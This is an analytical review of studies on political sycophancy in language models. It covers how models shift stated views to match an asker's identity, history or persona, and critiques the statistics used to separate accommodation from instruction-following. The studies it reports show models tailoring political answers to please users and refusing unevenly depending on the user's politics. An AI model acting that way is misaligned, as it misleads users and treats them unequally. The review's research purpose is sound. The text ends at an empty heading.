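A persona instruction specifies which side a model should take, so a model that takes that side may only be following the instruction. To test for accommodation, an evaluator removes the instruction and varies the identity of the asker, keeping the question and answer options the same. A model that supports a higher minimum wage when a progressive asks, and opposes it when a conservative asks, has accommodated the asker.

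Early tests measured whether chatbots agreed with opinions stated to them. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, sent 333 opinions adapted from tweets to five chatbots, which agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. But a chatbot that agrees that climate change is a serious threat might take that position with anyone. Asking the same model one question while posing as different people avoids this problem.

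### Six models and 30,990 answers

Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel ran this test in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. In April 2026, they put 1,643 questions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions were the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz and 1,556 Pew survey items. Of the survey items, 1,540 had usable answers from Democrats and Republicans.

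Each model first answered every question without an introduction, giving 9,858 answers in total. The researchers then kept both quizzes and the 500 survey items on which the two parties differ most, and asked these 587 questions under six conditions, which added 21,132 answers. In the two main conditions, the question followed the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat".

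To score the survey items, Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the answer scale to match another. If a model's answer is 0.4 steps from Democrats' answers and 1.5 steps from Republicans', the item counts as closer to Democrats. The ranges below cover the six models:

| Asker | Share of the 500 items closer to Democrats |
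|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Not specified | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the Political Compass Test, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), it moved GPT-5 from −1.07 to +0.47. Only GPT-4o stayed left of center. The survey items deserve more weight, because the Political Compass Test has more statements where agreeing counts as right-wing.

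Two controls show that adding an introduction does not by itself cause this effect. When the asker was introduced as a university researcher auditing language models, the share stayed within 5 points of the baseline. For the 30 most partisan items, Törnberg and Schimmel also introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework or a retiree. These introductions changed the average distance from Democrats' answers by between −0.01 and +0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with +0.47 for the conservative Republican.

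Chance cannot explain the result either. The researchers repeated the main conditions three more times. The standard deviation between repeated answers to the conservative asker averaged 0.034, compared with an average shift of about 0.15 on the same 500 items.

### The ceiling on leftward movement

The conservative sentence brought the models' answers 0.081 closer to Republicans' on average, and the progressive one brought them only 0.010 closer to Democrats'. Törnberg and Schimmel report this as an eightfold asymmetry. They suggest that models already answer as if the default asker wants a left-leaning answer, so stating that the asker is a progressive changes little.

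The exact ratio means little because its denominator is close to zero. A regression that measures both shifts by their distance from Democrats gives a ratio of about 13. With four answers per question instead of one, the average shift under the progressive sentence disappears on that measure, so there is no meaningful ratio.

Distance can also miss movement to the left. Suppose half of Democrats "strongly support" a policy and half "somewhat support" it. A model that switches from "somewhat" to "strongly" has moved left, but it is exactly as far from Democrats' answers as before.

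The share of items closer to Democrats rises by 10 to 17 points for the progressive asker and falls by 28 to 62 points for the conservative asker. But the share starts at 70–77%, so it has much less room to rise than to fall. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, it rises from 73.5% to 89% for the progressive asker, 58% of the way to 100%, and falls to 28.5% for the conservative asker, 61% of the way to 0%. Relative to the available room, the two shifts are about equal. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence that models accommodate conservatives more readily, or that they assume a progressive is asking.

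### Whether the cue works as an instruction

The prompt "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker. But people often use "As a" to assign a model a role, so a model might treat the prompt as an instruction to answer like a conservative. The shift in its answers would then be compliance. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift but argue that it cannot explain all of it.

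As part of their case, Törnberg and Schimmel report that the further left a model leaned at baseline, the further right it moved for the conservative asker (r = 0.80). They argue that if models were only following instructions, the most left-leaning ones should have moved least.

However, the correlation can arise mechanically, because the size of a shift depends on where a model starts. Suppose three models give left-leaning answers to 60%, 70% and 80% of questions at baseline, and all end at 30% after the conservative sentence:

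| Model | Baseline | With the sentence | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 30 | 50 |

The correlation between baseline and shift is exactly 1, and it would be the same whether the models had tailored their answers to suit a conservative user or followed an instruction to answer as a conservative.

The models do not even have to end at the same point. If their end positions are unrelated to their baselines, the expected correlation is

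r = σ_B / √(σ_B² + σ_E²)

where σ_B is the standard deviation of the baselines and σ_E that of the end positions. If the two are equal, r is 0.71. It reaches 0.80 when the end positions vary three quarters as much as the baselines.

Comparing the baselines directly with the end positions avoids this problem. The paper's supplement lists both for the 30 most partisan items. Models that started closer to Democrats tended to end further from them, with a correlation of 0.55, so the mechanical effect may not fully explain the result. But the correlation depends heavily on GPT-5, which started closest to Democrats and ended furthest from them. Without GPT-5, it is 0.18. Even a real relationship would not rule out instruction-following, because a model that is unusually good at playing roles could produce the same pattern.

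Six models are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 computed from six pairs of values runs from −0.03 to 0.98.

Two other conditions provide better evidence against reading the shifts as instruction-following. The asker was a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation in one and at the progressive Center for American Progress in the other. Both introductions said only that the researcher was "studying policy attitudes". Neither contained "As a" or a request for a view, yet both produced the same pattern of shifts on a smaller scale. A model could still have used the think tank's name as a cue for which answer to give, but these introductions were much less likely to prompt it to adopt a role.

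### The expected-answer probe

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models directly what answer the asker wanted. For the 30 most partisan items, each model first named the answer that "the person asking this question wants to hear", then gave its own. The researchers asked each item twice in each of the six conditions. Of the 2,160 requests, 2,038 produced two readable answers.

When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the answer most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time for the progressive asker and 19% of the time for the conservative one. The sentence about the asker therefore changed the models' predictions of what that person wanted. Accommodation requires such a change, and the correlation does not show whether it occurred.

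The probe does not show that this expectation caused the models' own answers. Each model named the expected answer first, and doing so may have influenced the answer it then gave as its own. A model that had taken on a conservative role might also give the conservative answer both as the expected answer and as its own.

The 75% is harder to interpret. Törnberg and Schimmel take it as a sign that the default prompt already implies an asker who wants a left-leaning answer. But a model might simply treat its best answer as the one the asker wants. That would produce a similar figure, because the models' baseline answers were closer to Democrats' 75% to 82% of the time on the 293 survey items with the largest partisan gaps.

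The models' descriptions also fit poorly with a strongly progressive asker. In a separate probe, 94% of 353 descriptions identified a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format. The average rating of that person's politics was 3.9, near the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). But a model's account of its expectations may differ from the process that produces its answers, so Törnberg and Schimmel treat the probe only as evidence about behaviour.

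A stronger version, which remains a proposal, would ask for the expected answer and the model's own answer in separate conversations, then compare them item by item. If the model is accommodating the person asking, its own answer should change mainly on the items where the expected answer changes.

### Steerability or sycophancy

Batzner and colleagues reached a different interpretation in *GermanPartiesQA*. They gave models 418 statements from German voting-advice questionnaires, along with a short description of a leading politician. In one version the politician was the user ("I am Friedrich Merz"), and in the other the model played the politician ("You are Friedrich Merz"). They expected models to adapt partly in the first version and fully in the second.

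The two versions produced similar answers. In Batzner and colleagues' 2024 results for GPT-3.5, agreement with the politician's own party changed as follows:

| Politician's party | No politician | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| CDU/CSU (conservative) | 54.7% | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| Greens | 63.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| FDP (economic liberal) | 53.3% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
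| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | 54.6% | 55.9% |
| The Left | 58.8% | 69.2% | 65.4% |

Some of the gaps are larger than chance would produce, since the standard deviation across ten runs was at most about 1.5 points. But neither version consistently moved the model further. The final paper, published in 2025, again found hardly any difference between the two versions, but it found large differences between models. The description of the CDU/CSU politician raised agreement with that party by more than 24 points for GPT-4o but only a little over 2 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

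Batzner and colleagues therefore prefer the term "persona-based steerability" to "sycophancy". Their definition covers any systematic shift towards the documented positions of the person in the prompt, whatever the reason. They add that "sycophancy" implies flattery, and that a benchmark cannot measure a model's intent or how people perceive its answers. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues identify five ways of measuring sycophancy in the wider literature and make the same criticism of it.

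The objection to the word is reasonable, but similar answers do not show that the two prompts work the same way. The answer Friedrich Merz would give to a political statement is usually also the one he would like to hear, so a model that tries to please him and a model that plays him will tend to give the same answer.

The studies also differ in whose opinion they request. Törnberg and Schimmel ask for "your view", meaning the model's. Batzner and colleagues introduce the politician in their "I am" prompt and then require "Agree", "Disagree" or "Neutral", so a model could reasonably answer on the politician's behalf. However, Törnberg and Schimmel had no "You are" condition, so their study does not show how much further a direct instruction would have moved the same models.

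The term "accommodation" describes a model's behaviour without implying a motive. If a model's answer shifts after a user says "I am...", the shift is accommodation if the model is still giving its own view, and compliance if it has taken the introduction as a role to play. Grouping both under "steerability" hides a practical difference, because users often reveal something about themselves but may never ask a model to play a role.

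### Setting the user's identity against other cues

A prompt can separate the influence of a user's political identity from that of their stated opinion by having the two favor different sides. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short factual news item that supported both sides. The study varied whether the model received a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion from the user, or both. Three language models, including two of the 13 tested, scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

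The description alone moved all 13 models towards the politics of the user's group. The gap between the rightward and leftward shifts ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. Llama 3.3 70B responded weakly to identity (4.6) but strongly to opinions (10.3). Kimi moved away from the user's opinion, so a test that used only opinions would have missed its strong response to identity. Across the models, the responses to identity and to opinions had a rank correlation of −0.76.

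When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-leaning opinion, the answers from Kimi and GPT-OSS 120B moved almost 7 points to the right, toward the group's usual views rather than toward what the user had just said. A simple tendency to agree with the user doesn't explain this shift well.

Fu and colleagues also assigned political personas to five of the models while varying the user's identity and opinion. The persona explained 11% to 25% of the variance in the models' stances, but at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user's cues moved them. A model playing a conservative still shifted in response to a progressive user, by about as much as it did without the persona. This suggests that compliance with the persona and accommodation to the user can occur together, and that their effects largely add up.

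The evidence has two weaknesses. The system prompt told the model that it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which encourages it to tailor the answer. The automatic scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63) in a check of 100 replies.

*Framing the Narrative* found the same kind of shift in newer models by pairing unchanged survey questions with biographies of 2,700 imaginary users. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had little effect, so the models responded mainly when the biography stated the user's politics. The study excluded Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts. That model failed to answer more often when the user was conservative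 than when the user was liberal.

### Cues in the conversation history

Users may reveal their politics long before they ask a political question. Joan Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested this situation with 7,500 scripted conversations on six commercial systems. The users were identical except for their political identity, which they revealed through small talk. They then asked a question, pressed twice for a direct answer, and asked the system to guess their ideology. Asking for the guess last kept it from influencing the earlier answers.

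On abortion, OpenAI's GPT accommodated every type of user, while Grok accommodated only conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Google's Gemma refused to take a position for anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, but its answers did not move towards their views. Researchers would need to record refusals to detect this difference in treatment, and should not count it as accommodation.

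All six systems adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. So when some of them held back on abortion, this reflected how they handle politics, not an inability to adapt. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six held the same position for every user.

Every user applied the same pressure, so pressure alone cannot explain the differences between users. A more serious alternative explanation is that Grok was agreeing with opinions the users had already expressed. Timoneda addressed this by having the users in the abortion conversations also ask about gun control, which they had not mentioned. Grok accommodated them on that topic too, so it must have inferred their likely position from the rest of the conversation.

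*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their normal questions, averaging 90 each. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini then wrote political explanations with and without a student's history, and the student rated how well each explanation reflected their views. The history brought explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. The difference was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

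A role instruction probably doesn't explain that result, since the students were using the chatbot for everyday tasks. The result also depended on accurate inference, as accommodation predicts. But the sample was small, and the same students judged both the accuracy of the inferences and the slant of the explanations. Students who discussed politics more may also have differed from the others in how they rated the answers.

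### Asking the model to ignore the asker

Another possible test adds an explicit request to disregard the asker's politics. Christian and Mazor (2026) tried something similar with personal disputes in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and included both sides' accounts in every prompt. Between prompts about the same dispute, only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed.

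GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B both favoured the user. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as if it did not know, reduced its bias but did not remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side. Qwen remained strongly biased towards the user under every instruction.

Christian and Mazor then showed each model how a fresh copy of itself had answered without knowing which side was the user's. This reduced the bias more than any of the instructions did, but some remained. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy's answer favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not.

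A political version of this test has been proposed but not run, and its result would be ambiguous. The shift could disappear because the prompt told the model to stop accommodating the user, or remain because the model can't disregard what it has read. Christian and Mazor found a similar failure to disregard information when the prompt gave the race and gender of a job or loan applicant rather than the user.

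A more precise request would clarify only that the model should not play the asker's identity as a role, for example, "I am a conservative Republican. Do not answer as one. I want your own view." A model that had mistaken the identity for a role should then return towards its baseline, while one that was accommodating the asker could continue, because the prompt contains no instruction against doing so.

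### Mentioning the same identity in the third person

Even without a role, the words "conservative Republican" could make conservative answers more likely simply by association. To test this, an evaluator could give the identity to somebody else, such as the asker's neighbour, and still ask for the model's own view. The three explanations predict different combinations of results:

| Text before the question | Accommodation | Mistaken role | Association with the words |
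|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a conservative Republican. I want your own view." | Shift | Shift | Shift |
| The same, with "Do not answer as one." | Shift | Little shift | Shift |
| "My neighbour is a conservative Republican. I want your own view." | Little shift | Little shift | Shift |

Existing studies have examined cases similar to the third row, but not that case itself. Jain and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which models agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third person. This result is consistent with accommodation, but it concerns stated beliefs rather than political identities.

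*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) found the opposite pattern with moral profiles. A utilitarian profile moved models' political positions by an average of 5.37 points in the third person and 3.67 in the first. However, the third-person prompts had the models work out what the profile implied, so a large shift could just mean that they did this task well. A test of accommodation therefore has to elicit the model's own view in every condition.

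The full comparison in the table is still a proposal. An evaluator would need several versions of the third-person sentence, because a model might assume that neighbours share the asker's politics. Replacing the neighbour with a colleague or a stranger in a news story would show whether the result depends on that assumption.

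## Testing how answers respond to stronger and mixed instructions

Evaluators test for accommodation by changing who asks a question, and for compliance by varying an explicit instruction in the prompt. A model that only followed instructions would take a more extreme position under a more extreme persona, move as readily to the right as to the left, and combine any two positions on request. When a model's answers depart from this pattern, the cause may be a limit or an association it learned in training, but it may also be the wording of the persona or the design of the questionnaire.

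### Stronger instructions

Bućan and colleagues wrote three economic-left personas, the most extreme of which is a revolutionary who regards all wealth as structural theft. GPT-5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite moved less from their baselines under this persona than under the middle one. On the economic score alone, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview also ended up less far left under the extreme persona than under the middle one, bringing the total to five of the seven models.

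The two counts differ because total displacement combines the economy and society scores. Suppose the middle persona moves a model 30 points on economy and 5 on society, while the extreme one moves it 28 and 15. The economic shift is smaller under the extreme persona, but total displacement grows from √(30² + 5²) = 30.4 to √(28² + 15²) = 31.8. For a persona about economics, the economic score is the more direct test of saturation, the point past which a stronger instruction doesn't move the answers further.

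Bućan and colleagues treat this pattern as their main evidence that sycophancy alone does not explain the spread. They argue that if a model only mirrored its prompt, its answers would keep shifting as the prompt became more extreme. The models rarely chose "neutral" under the revolutionary persona, so a shift to neutral answers does not explain the pattern either. Safety training might limit extreme answers, or a model might be near the edge of the positions it learned, but the researchers consider neither explanation established.

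A model that only follows instructions could produce the same pattern, because the questionnaire has a maximum score. Under the revolutionary persona, the models averaged 7.85 points from the far-left end of the 100-point scale, so a stronger instruction had little room to move them further. A ceiling would flatten the scores without lowering them, but which persona scored higher would then depend on chance. If each model were equally likely to score higher under either persona, there would be a 23% chance that at least five of the seven scored lower under the extreme one.

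A model that plays a revolutionary faithfully might also reject moderate left-wing proposals. Someone who wants to abolish private wealth could oppose a tax on the rich because it leaves ownership unchanged. On the questionnaire, that answer would count as a step to the right, even though the model had followed the persona closely. An odd phrase in the extreme persona could lower the score too, since each persona had only one wording.

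The individual answers could help separate these explanations. If the persona rejects reform, the drop should come mainly from statements about reform. A ceiling should produce small changes spread across many statements. If safety training limits the answers, the effect should appear on statements where the revolutionary answer is most extreme. Testing several wordings of the persona would show whether the drop depends on one phrase. Without these checks, saturation is weak evidence that the model is not following the prompt.

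A limit far from the end of the scale is more informative. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* found such a limit in free-text answers about governments restricting people's rights. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 (strongly rejecting the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorsing it). Without a system prompt, Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27, the second-lowest score among the 11 models. With a system prompt to defend government authority, Gemma averaged nearly 5, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 2.4.

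Claude's answers could have moved much further up the scale, and the same prompt moved Gemma's almost to the top, so the difference must come from the models. Claude's answers also moved less in English than in Romanian or Chinese, perhaps because its safety training carries over imperfectly to other languages. But this kind of limit narrows the range of viewpoints a model can be prompted to express. Although it shows that Claude does not fully comply with the prompt, it does not show that Claude can express many viewpoints.

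An instruction to be moderate can also have a partial effect, making answers milder but seldom changing which side they take. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a centrist persona lowered the share of economic statements on which Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" from 61% to 21%. But 64% of its economic answers leaned left, compared with 71% at baseline, and the libertarian share on the social statements stayed at about 70%. A compliant model could respond this way if it took "centrist" to mean "not extreme", particularly because the Political Compass Test has no neutral option. An evaluator who saw only the average position would see a move to the centre but miss how few answers had changed sides.

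### Opposite directions

To judge whether a model follows left-wing and right-wing instructions equally well, an evaluator needs both displacement and proximity. Suppose an economic score runs from 0 (far right) to 100 (far left), and a model's baseline is 70:

| Persona | Target | Position reached | Displacement | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | 95 | 25 | 5 |
| Right | 0 | 15 | 55 | 15 |

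The right-wing persona moves the model more than twice as far as the left-wing persona does, but the model ends up closer to the target with the left-wing persona. Both results follow from the baseline, which is 30 points from the left target and 70 from the right. The model covers 83% of the distance to the left and 79% of the distance to the right, so it follows the two instructions about equally well.

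Bućan and colleagues found the same reversal on economics. These are their averages for the strongest personas:

| Persona | Displacement | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

Six of the seven models started left of centre on economics, so their answers had more room to move right. Reporting only displacement would therefore make models seem easier to steer to the right, when much of the difference comes from where they start.

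The baseline explains the other two rows less well, because the authoritarian persona moved the models' average farther than the libertarian persona did and also brought it closer to the end of the scale. These rows use the society score, which runs from tradition to progress and reflects the personas only indirectly. The government score, which runs from authority to liberty, is a better test. On that score, the authoritarian persona moved the average 89% of the way from the baseline to the end of the scale, and the libertarian persona moved it 67% of the way.

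Every persona shifted the models in the expected direction, so Bućan and colleagues conclude that the models all comply but differ in how far they move. However, the models came closer to full authoritarianism than to full libertarianism, even after allowing for the baseline. The cause could be the models, the statements, or a libertarian persona that implied less extreme answers.

Bernardelle and colleagues found a larger asymmetry with explicit labels. They added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each of their 200,000 personas and measured how far the label moved the persona's position on the Political Compass Test. Positive numbers are shifts towards the economic right or towards authoritarianism:

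| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | Social | "Left-libertarian": economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
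| Llama-3.1-70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |

For the three large models, the right-authoritarian label produced shifts roughly three to six times as large as the left-libertarian label did. Most personas were already in the left-libertarian quarter of the map without a label, so the size of the shifts doesn't show which instruction the models followed more faithfully. The labels also don't set an exact target, because a left-libertarian wouldn't necessarily give the most extreme answer to every statement.

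The baseline does not explain why three of the four small models moved to the economic right under the left-libertarian label. Qwen2.5-7B moved further right under that label than under "right-authoritarian". One possible cause is the word "libertarian", which Americans often use for supporters of free markets. Replacing the label with "left-wing and socially liberal" would test this. If the shift disappeared, the cause would be a misreading of the label rather than resistance to left-wing positions.

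A model's default stance may also be a poor guide to how easily instructions can steer the model. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested seven models by having them write statements supporting assigned stances. The models were better at supporting the stance they had favoured in a multiple-choice survey only 51.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

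### Mixed personas

Each of the 12 personas in Bućan and colleagues' main experiment covered only one dimension. They left the economically left but traditional area of the map almost empty, along with the economically right but progressive area. The researchers so ran two smaller experiments with personas that specified two positions at once. One combined economic positions with authority or liberty, as in "The Order-Bound Capitalist". The other combined them with tradition or progress, as in "The Faithful Distributist", who is left-wing on economics and traditional on social questions. Each model completed the questionnaire five times per persona.

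In these experiments, coverage means the area of the four-sided shape formed by a model's four average positions, as a share of the whole map. It ranged from 12.8% to 38.7% on the map of economy and government, and from 10.6% to 32.9% on the map of economy and society. Qwen, Grok, GPT-5 and Kimi covered at least 23% of both maps, while Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini covered at most 15.3% of either.

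The distance between a model's position and each requested corner is more informative than the area its positions cover, because area can make a model's range look smaller than it is. A square with sides half as long as the map's covers only 25% of the map. Area also shrinks when a model reaches some combinations but not others. A model that reached two opposite corners exactly but stayed in the centre for the other two personas would have 0% coverage, because its four positions would lie on a line.

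The models came closer to familiar combinations of positions than to unusual ones. On the map of economy and society, all seven ended 5.8 to 12.9 points closer, on average, to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the other two. On the map of economy and government, six models came 2.7 to 11.4 points closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners. The seventh, Grok, came about equally close to all four corners on that map, but it had the second-largest gap on the map of economy and society.

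Personas that specified only economics and government also changed the models' scores on society. Each model's highest and lowest society scores under these personas differed by 32 to 62 points. The authoritarian-right persona moved all seven models into the traditional half of the scale, while the other three left them all in the progressive half.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* found a similar problem on the Political Compass Test. It measured directional agreement, the share of answers on the side that a persona calls for. A model that answers at random, or agrees with everything, scores 50%. These are the results for the largest model in each family:

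| Persona | Gemma 3 27B: economic | Social | Qwen 3 32B: economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian-left | 84% | 94% | 79% | 89% |
| Libertarian-right | 85% | 70% | 76% | 68% |
| Authoritarian-left | 89% | 53% | 83% | 46% |
| Authoritarian-right | 77% | 81% | 67% | 75% |

Under the authoritarian-left persona, both models gave mostly left-wing economic answers, but their social answers showed almost no consistent move towards authoritarianism. Refusals do not explain this, because a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the explanations for the social answers.

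Liu and colleagues had earlier found a version of the same weakness. Their personas combined a group with a stance, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. They called a persona incongruous if the stance was less common inside the group than outside it in Pew surveys. GPT-4 judged which of two opposing stances each generated statement supported. On political topics, the models expressed the requested stance 92.5% of the time for congruous personas and 75.9% for incongruous ones. Across politics, race and gender, the average gap was 9.7 percentage points.

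Without any group in the prompt, the models expressed the political stance 91.6% of the time. A matching group therefore barely helped, whereas a conflicting one lowered the success rate by about 16 points. The models were early ones, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The test is still a good one because the prompt stated the stance outright, so a model that only followed the prompt would have had no reason to write in favour of the other side.

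### Side effects of an instruction

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, separate two ways of missing a target. Miscalibration is moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction. A side effect is movement in a direction that the user did not request. Let z₀ be the starting position, z* the target and ẑ the position reached. Then

miscalibration = |error along the requested direction| / ‖z* − z₀‖

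side effect = |error at right angles to it| / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Suppose a model starts at 60 on both economy and society, and it is instructed to move to 90 on economy and stay at 60 on society. If it reaches 80 on economy and 75 on society, it falls 10 points short of the requested 30-point move on economy, so the miscalibration is 10/30 ≈ 0.33. The total distance moved is √(20² + 15²) = 25 points, and the unrequested move on society is 15 points, so the side effect is 15/25 = 0.60.

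Chang and colleagues applied these measures to 2,048 requests to rewrite texts, for example to make them more formal or easier to read. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects remained large. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, with a median of 0.718. Telling models not to change anything else did not solve the problem, but generating many versions and choosing the best one reduced it, which suggests the models could produce better rewrites than their first attempts.

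These tasks had nothing to do with politics, so unwanted movement does not necessarily come from political training. Models may link any features that often occur together in text, such as formality and difficulty. Sampling many answers under a mixed persona would show whether a model cannot produce an unusual political combination or is just unlikely to produce it in a single attempt.

### Where the political combinations come from

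The 8values questionnaire could account for part of the pattern in Bućan and colleagues' experiments. Some of its statements count towards several scores, so one answer can change a model's economic and social scores at once. As a result, no combination of answers can produce some positions on the map. Recomputing the scores without these statements, or repeating the experiments with another questionnaire, would show how much this matters.

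No statement in the reconstructed scoring rule for the Political Compass Test counts towards both axes, so overlap in scoring can't explain why the authoritarian-left persona had so little effect on the social answers. The content of the statements might explain it. Given this persona, Gemma 3 27B rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, and rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. The test counts both answers as libertarian, but a real left-wing authoritarian could easily give them.

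Liu and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to a questionnaire, because the prompt named the exact stance that GPT-4 was later used to detect. When a model argued for the opposite stance, the group label most likely outweighed the instruction. This is the clearest evidence that at least some models have learned which views usually go together and apply that knowledge even when the prompt contradicts it.

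Such associations also exist among people. If a persona specifies only authoritarian and right-wing positions, traditional social views are a reasonable guess, so a shift on that unmentioned dimension is not necessarily an error. It is an error if the prompt explicitly asks for a different combination. Such combinations are not rare. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of Pew data, 44.5% of Americans who identified as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

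Survey data could show whether a model exaggerates these associations. Suppose 30% of economically left-wing respondents give traditional answers on social questions. A model that gives such answers for 30% of otherwise varied economically left-wing personas reproduces the real association, while a model that does so for 5% exaggerates it. Both models would show side effects on a political map and capture some of the link between economic and social views, but the second would understate how much left-wing people disagree on social questions.

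### Agreement between models

If several companies' models respond to a persona in the same way, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one model. To measure how similar the responses were, Bućan and colleagues calculated how far the persona moved each model's average answer to each of the 70 statements, then correlated the rank order of these shifts for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.81 for the strongest economic-right persona, 0.79 for the authoritarian one, 0.73 for the economic left and 0.66 for the libertarian one. Under the authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three quarters of the statements.

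Randomly shuffling the shifts between statements gave correlations near zero, so the agreement between models is not due to chance. But any models that interpret the persona correctly would pass this test, since an authoritarian persona should increase agreement with authoritarian statements and reduce agreement with libertarian ones. If each kind makes up half of the questionnaire, two models that agree on the direction of every shift have an expected rank correlation of 0.75, even if the sizes of their shifts are unrelated. This is because the division into upward and downward shifts accounts for three quarters of the variance in the ranks. The observed correlations may therefore show little more than that the models can distinguish authoritarian statements from libertarian ones.

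Shared competence would produce this result, but so would a shared stereotype of an authoritarian, or training on many of the same texts, including text that other models generated. Similar baselines also add to the similarity, because if every model strongly disagrees with a statement at baseline, every model has a lot of room to move towards agreeing with it. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what causes the similarity.

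The correlations also rose with the strength of the persona, from 0.46 to 0.77 to 0.79 for the authoritarian one. Bućan and colleagues suggest that stronger personas push different models towards a common pattern. Random variation could also produce this rise, because it makes up a larger share of small shifts than of large ones. If half of the variance in each model's shifts were random, two models with identical underlying shifts would have a correlation of only 0.5.

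A stricter comparison would recode every shift so that a positive number means movement towards the persona's side, then correlate the sizes, which would remove the agreement that comes from direction alone. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much removing a shared component can matter. The researchers measured how 57 persona attributes, such as tolerance for risk, affected the choices of small open models before and after post-training. For each attribute, they estimated a gain, the factor by which post-training strengthened or weakened its effect.

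When the researchers reworded the prompts, the old and new gains had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99, but this fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 after they subtracted the average gain. The first figure was high because the gains were all close to their average. For example, the gains 2.0, 2.2 and 1.9 have a similarity of 0.99 to the gains 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2. But the two sets differ from their averages by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their correlation is −1.

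The patterns also predicted poorly across models. Zhou and colleagues took the gains from one model, adjusted their overall strength and used them to predict another model's answers. In 40 of 42 cases, these predictions were less accurate than those made by applying one common factor to every attribute. Two models can therefore both respond strongly to personas but differ in how they respond to particular attributes.

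Comparing the models with people could show whether the models portray authoritarians accurately or share a stereotype of them. Surveys show which statements most clearly divide authoritarians from everyone else. If the models' shifts resembled each other much more than they resembled these differences between real people, a shared stereotype would be the better explanation. Using statements about newly invented policies would reduce the influence of shared texts, since no model could have seen those statements in training.

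### Steerability as evidence of comprehension

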